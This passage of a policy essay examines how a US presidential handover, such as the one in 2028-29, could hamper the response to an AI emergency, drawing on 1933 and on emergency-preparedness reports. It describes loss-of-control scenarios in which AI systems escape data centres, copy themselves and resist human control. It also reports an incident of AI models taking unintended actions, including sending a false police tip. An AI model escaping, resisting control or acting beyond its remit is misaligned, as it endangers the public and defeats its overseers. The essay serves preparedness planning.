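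A narrow agreement also does a successor less harm if it turns out to be wrong. Bush's loans bound Obama for ten weeks at most. Lula accepted a budget target that economists in his own party criticised, and he had to keep to it for at least a year. In his February letter, Hoover asked Roosevelt to commit to more than Obama or Lula did, and he set no date at which Roosevelt could reconsider.

### What a shorter gap takes away

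Cutting the interregnum by six weeks also gave new governments less time to prepare. The National Task Force on Election Crises' *Presidential Transition Improvement Act* (2024) lists some of the work: learning about national security threats, choosing and vetting cabinet members and lower-ranking officials, obtaining security clearances and starting on a budget. An incoming president now has about 4,000 posts to fill. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that the dispute over the 2000 election had halved the normal transition and slowed the appointment of George W. Bush's senior officials.

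Roosevelt announced his Treasury secretary 105 days after the election, whereas Obama named Geithner after 20. The modern calendar would have given Roosevelt only 73 days between election and inauguration, though he might well have chosen faster with less time. Congress has partly made up for the shorter gap by helping candidates prepare before the vote, which wastes the loser's work but costs little. This early preparation suits routine tasks such as vetting, but it is less useful for an emergency that begins after the election, in December.

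A shorter transition would not have solved the problem in Korea or Brazil either. Brazil's currency fell most steeply before the election, when there was no president-elect to consult. Korea had less than five days' worth of dollars left on the day Kim Dae-jung won, so the outgoing and incoming governments could not have waited even a week for him to take office before acting.

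## What would a transfer of power do to the handling of an AI emergency?

Americans will next elect a president on 7 November 2028, and the winner will take office 74 days later, on 20 January 2029. The Constitution bars Donald Trump from a third term, so the presidency will change hands whichever party wins. If an AI system caused an emergency in those weeks, the outgoing president would have the power to respond and the president-elect would inherit the consequences, much as in 1933. The handover would do the most harm in an emergency that lasted for weeks and needed repeated presidential decisions. It would matter less in one that was over in hours, because nobody would have time to consult the president-elect.

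### How likely is an emergency in the 2028–29 gap?

The gap takes up 74 of the 1,461 days in a four-year cycle, so an emergency that starts at a random moment has a 5 per cent chance of starting in it. A long emergency is more likely to overlap with the gap, because it can also start earlier and continue into it. If it lasts six months, the chance is (74 + 183) ÷ 1,461, or about 18 per cent. Long emergencies are plausible, because the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) suggests that people would probably lose control of an advanced AI system gradually.

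These figures assume that an emergency will happen at some point and is equally likely at any time. But the risk may rise sharply when AI becomes much more capable, and forecasters disagree widely about when that will be.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR estimates that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, largely because AI now does some of the work. If the 2027 forecast is right, the outgoing president will have been dealing with such systems for a year or so by the 2028 election, and the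 handover will interrupt that work.

Nine months earlier, two of the same forecasters had expected a slower pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real events with a scenario they had helped to publish in April 2025, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 and include the inauguration. By July, preliminary data put the pace nearer 75 per cent. The scenario's period ends 32 months after publication, which becomes about 43 months at that pace (32 ÷ 0.75), so it would end in November 2028, the month of the election. A fairly small revision to the pace can therefore change which president would face the hardest months.

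The slow forecast comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked them when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Under its strict definition, AI had to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Experts gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039.

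The panel probably underestimates how fast AI is progressing. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success. METR credited an Anthropic model with 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, while experts did better but still underestimated it.

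An AI emergency does not require artificial general intelligence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. If the chance is 50 per cent, spread evenly over 24 years, the chance of such an event during the 74-day transition is about 0.4 per cent. The chance would be considerably higher under the fast forecast, but even then cheap preparations would be easier to justify than expensive ones.

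### Who would decide, and with what powers?

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposes that two White House bodies, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, lead coordination through a joint working group on AI. The group would write playbooks setting out the government's powers and the officials to alert. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models, would give technical advice. The leaders of both White House bodies normally leave with the president, so under this plan the people in charge would change on 20 January, while most of the technical staff could stay.

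The same report reviews existing laws that a president or federal agency could use.

| Law | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | Unlocks more than 130 powers in other laws | Creates no new power itself |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Control of international transactions | The threat must come at least in substantial part from abroad |
| Defense Production Act | Orders to industry and demands for information | Key powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them by 1 November |
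| Federal Information Security Modernization Act | Emergency orders to secure or disconnect government computers | Covers only civilian federal agencies |

The second of these laws descends from section 5 of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Roosevelt used to close the banks. In 1977 Congress restricted that section to wartime and passed the new act for peacetime emergencies. If a model escaped from an American company's data centre in Virginia, government lawyers would have to decide whether the threat was foreign enough for the new act to apply. Hoover's attorney general had a similar doubt about the older law on the night of 2 March 1933.

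How much a handover matters depends partly on the kind of incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases in which an AI system works against human control. For accidents, it proposes circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed beforehand, like the halts that stop trading when share prices plunge. If a system resists control, officials would escalate from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and, at worst, power supplies. Those steps need deliberate authorisation at the national-security level.

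A circuit-breaker works the same way whoever is president, but an escalation that begins in early January might reach its most drastic step on 21 January, when the decision would fall to a president who took no part in the earlier ones. A president with a week left in office would also find it hard to order a shutdown that might cut off hospitals and might not be necessary.

There is also no agreed point at which an AI incident becomes an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Without a clear threshold, a president who wants to leave the decision to his successor can argue that the evidence isn't strong enough yet.

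In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, rehearsed the response to an AI emergency. They ran the same exercise four times with different groups, including current and former officials, who played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world. The players wanted a detailed response plan, but thought the United States had neither a plan nor the means to carry one out. They also noted that companies had most of the expertise, and that the government would need the owners of affected networks to tell it what the agents were doing.

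None of this planning seems to treat a change of president as a problem in its own right. Smith and colleagues told players to assume that national politics remained much as it was. Neither the nine main recommendations of Egan and colleagues nor those of Somani and colleagues address the subject. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was published six months before a presidential handover. It recommended a permanent emergency unit, regular drills and agreed triggers for action, but none of its ten recommendations addresses a change of president.

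In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) present a method that could quite easily include a transfer of power. They argue that governments need to know well before a crisis "who will act, and with what authority, resources, and expertise". They build scenarios from three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations for each type of threat. Adding a fourth condition, whether the president is about to leave office, would make sixteen. In their small pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated, with no substitutes. If that finding is correct, losing even one needed capability during a handover could make the whole response fail.

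### How fast did AI policy change in January 2025?

Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report regularly to the government. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he confirmed to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda he rescinded that day, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

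Biden's government had also issued a rule on exports of advanced AI chips on 13 January, a week before it left office, and had given companies until 15 May to comply. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that on 13 May the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule and began to rescind it. The four-month compliance period let the new administration drop the rule before most companies had to follow it.

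These reversals matter in an emergency because companies can anticipate them. In December 2028 an outgoing president might order a company to switch off a profitable model. If the company expects the next president to cancel the order, it has good reason to spend six weeks contesting it in court. Hoover's commitment to the gold standard had the same weakness, because everyone knew when it would end.

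January 2025 is only a partial guide, though, because no AI emergency was under way and Trump was replacing policies he had opposed. A new president would think harder before lifting an order that was containing a dangerous system. Some of the government's expertise also survived, because the new administration kept a unit that had started work under Biden and renamed it CAISI.

### How soon would a government learn of an incident?

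In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) mentions a false tip to Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide and 20 visa forms submitted through a State Department website. Fortune and The Business Times reported that month that the model had sent the tip in July, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

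The tip did little harm, since the police system marked it as spam. But a two-month delay would last most of the next interregnum. If a similar incident happened the day after the election, the government would hear of it around 8 January, 12 days before the inauguration. A company would presumably report something dangerous sooner if it noticed the problem, but in Philadelphia part of the delay was in noticing.

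When Egan and colleagues wrote in late 2025, the federal government relied on AI companies to share such information voluntarily and had limited capacity to check it. CAISI received $10–20 million for the 2025 financial year, while its British counterpart was due to receive $88 million for 2026. Officials in 1933 were much better informed because they had daily gold figures and regular bank examinations.

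### Where does the comparison with 1933 hold?

Doubt about Roosevelt's policy helped to drive the run on gold, and in February Hoover asked him for a public statement to reassure the country. An AI system copying itself between data centres would spread at the same rate whoever had won the election. No statement from the president-elect would slow it, so Hoover's request has no close equivalent in that kind of emergency.

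People would still react to what they expected the next president to do. If an AI company thought the new president would restrict the training of large models, it would want to finish training its own before 20 January, just as people holding dollars in 1933 wanted to exchange them for gold before 4 March. That could make the transition more dangerous even if no incident had happened yet. This is an inference from incentives, and the evidence from 1933 concerns only money.

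By Thursday 2 March 1933, officials had agreed on the remedy and lawyers were drafting it. The players in the RAND exercise had not agreed on a response, because the right one depended on who had attacked. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they could hardly do both. An outgoing and an incoming president who disagreed about the culprit would be further apart than Hoover and Roosevelt were that night. Their disagreement might be easier to settle, though, because evidence can identify an attacker, whereas it could never have persuaded Roosevelt that the New Deal was causing the panic.

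Delay could also do far more harm in an AI emergency than it did in 1933, so the low estimate of the harm from three days' delay then is not reassuring. Depositors in 1933 soon returned most of the currency they had withdrawn. But if someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the numbers anyone would need to run it, Egan and colleagues think recovering them would be virtually impossible. And if an escaped model doubled its copies every day, three days of argument between two administrations would leave eight times as many to find.

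Private companies' control of the evidence would both help and hurt the response. The engineers who understood the system would keep their jobs on 20 January, so the handover would not remove the people best able to contain the emergency. But the company that caused the incident might also be the main source of information about it, and would have a strong interest in making it look minor. The two administrations could easily hear different accounts from different companies.

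The closest parallel between March 1933 and an AI emergency is the bargaining problem between the outgoing president and the president-elect. An outgoing president who shuts down part of the internet takes the blame for the disruption and can't prove what he prevented. A president-elect who endorses the shutdown shares that blame before he has any power, so each has a reason to wait for the other to act.

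### Which preparations does the evidence support?

Joint briefings would probably help more in an AI emergency than they would have in 1933. Roosevelt knew the banks were in trouble but disagreed with Hoover about what to do, whereas in an AI incident the outgoing and incoming teams might have different information. The president-elect's advisers should hear from the same government experts and company engineers as the president's, preferably in the same room.

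Officials should also draft orders and settle the legal questions before the election. In 1933 Awalt had drafts ready, but nobody had settled the legal question in time. An AI order should cover one specific action, such as disconnecting a named data centre, and should expire about two weeks after the inauguration unless the new president renews it. That is slightly later than the expiry Roosevelt proposed for Hoover's bank holiday. The order would keep the system contained while the new president decided what to do, without committing them to their predecessor's policy.

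If an AI emergency is under way when power changes hands, the experts and a few political appointees should stay until it is over, as Treasury officials did in March 1933. This would have few drawbacks, but the appointees can stay only if the new president asks them to, so the two administrations should agree in advance on who would stay.

The January 2025 handover showed that a new president can revoke an executive order within hours, which is a reason to put any reporting duty in an act of Congress. A new law would also meet critics' objection that Biden had stretched a defence law to regulate industry in peacetime. Somani and colleagues want governments to consider mandatory reporting, while Egan and colleagues would use it only if voluntary sharing fails.

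Circuit-breakers would avoid the handover problem altogether for the incidents they suit. Gruetzemacher thinks governments and companies could install them now with fairly little political difficulty, but that doesn't show they would work. A rehearsal would be easier still to arrange. The RAND exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation from the players, so officials could set one in December 2028 and give half the roles to an incoming team.

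The case for asking a president-elect to endorse his predecessor's whole AI policy is much weaker. A promise to leave one order in place for two weeks would be far easier to give, and would be enough to discourage a company from waiting for the order to end.

### What if a president abused the powers?

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) warns that AI crises could give presidents a lasting excuse for emergency rule. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, argues that courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies and that the main limit has been that emergencies end. AI might remove that limit by making serious attacks a constant threat. He imagines a crisis that passes in 48 hours, after which the government's new surveillance of networks and payments continues. More than 40 national emergencies were already in force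 when he spoke.

One of his examples is Roosevelt's closure of the banks, and what followed supports his argument. Less than a month later, Roosevelt used the same section of the law, which Congress had just widened, to order Americans to surrender their gold. In 1973 a Senate committee found that the emergency Roosevelt had declared in March 1933 had never formally ended.

The danger is greater in an interregnum. An outgoing president no longer has to face the voters, and one who rejected the election result could use an AI emergency as a pretext to stay in power. Ready-made orders would make that easier. Mengesha and colleagues list concentration of power as one of their four main types of AI threat, so a careless emergency plan could increase that threat while reducing another.

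Leaving the orders unwritten would do little to prevent abuse, though. A president who wants to abuse an emergency can have lawyers draft an order in a day, and it is likely to be broader than one that officials, Congress and outside lawyers have had a year to criticise. Narrow wording and an expiry date would help, but a president could keep renewing the order if no one else had to approve it. A better safeguard would be a law under which any AI emergency order lapses within a few weeks unless both houses of Congress vote to extend it. Since the new Congress now meets on 3 January, newly elected members could cast that vote before the inauguration.
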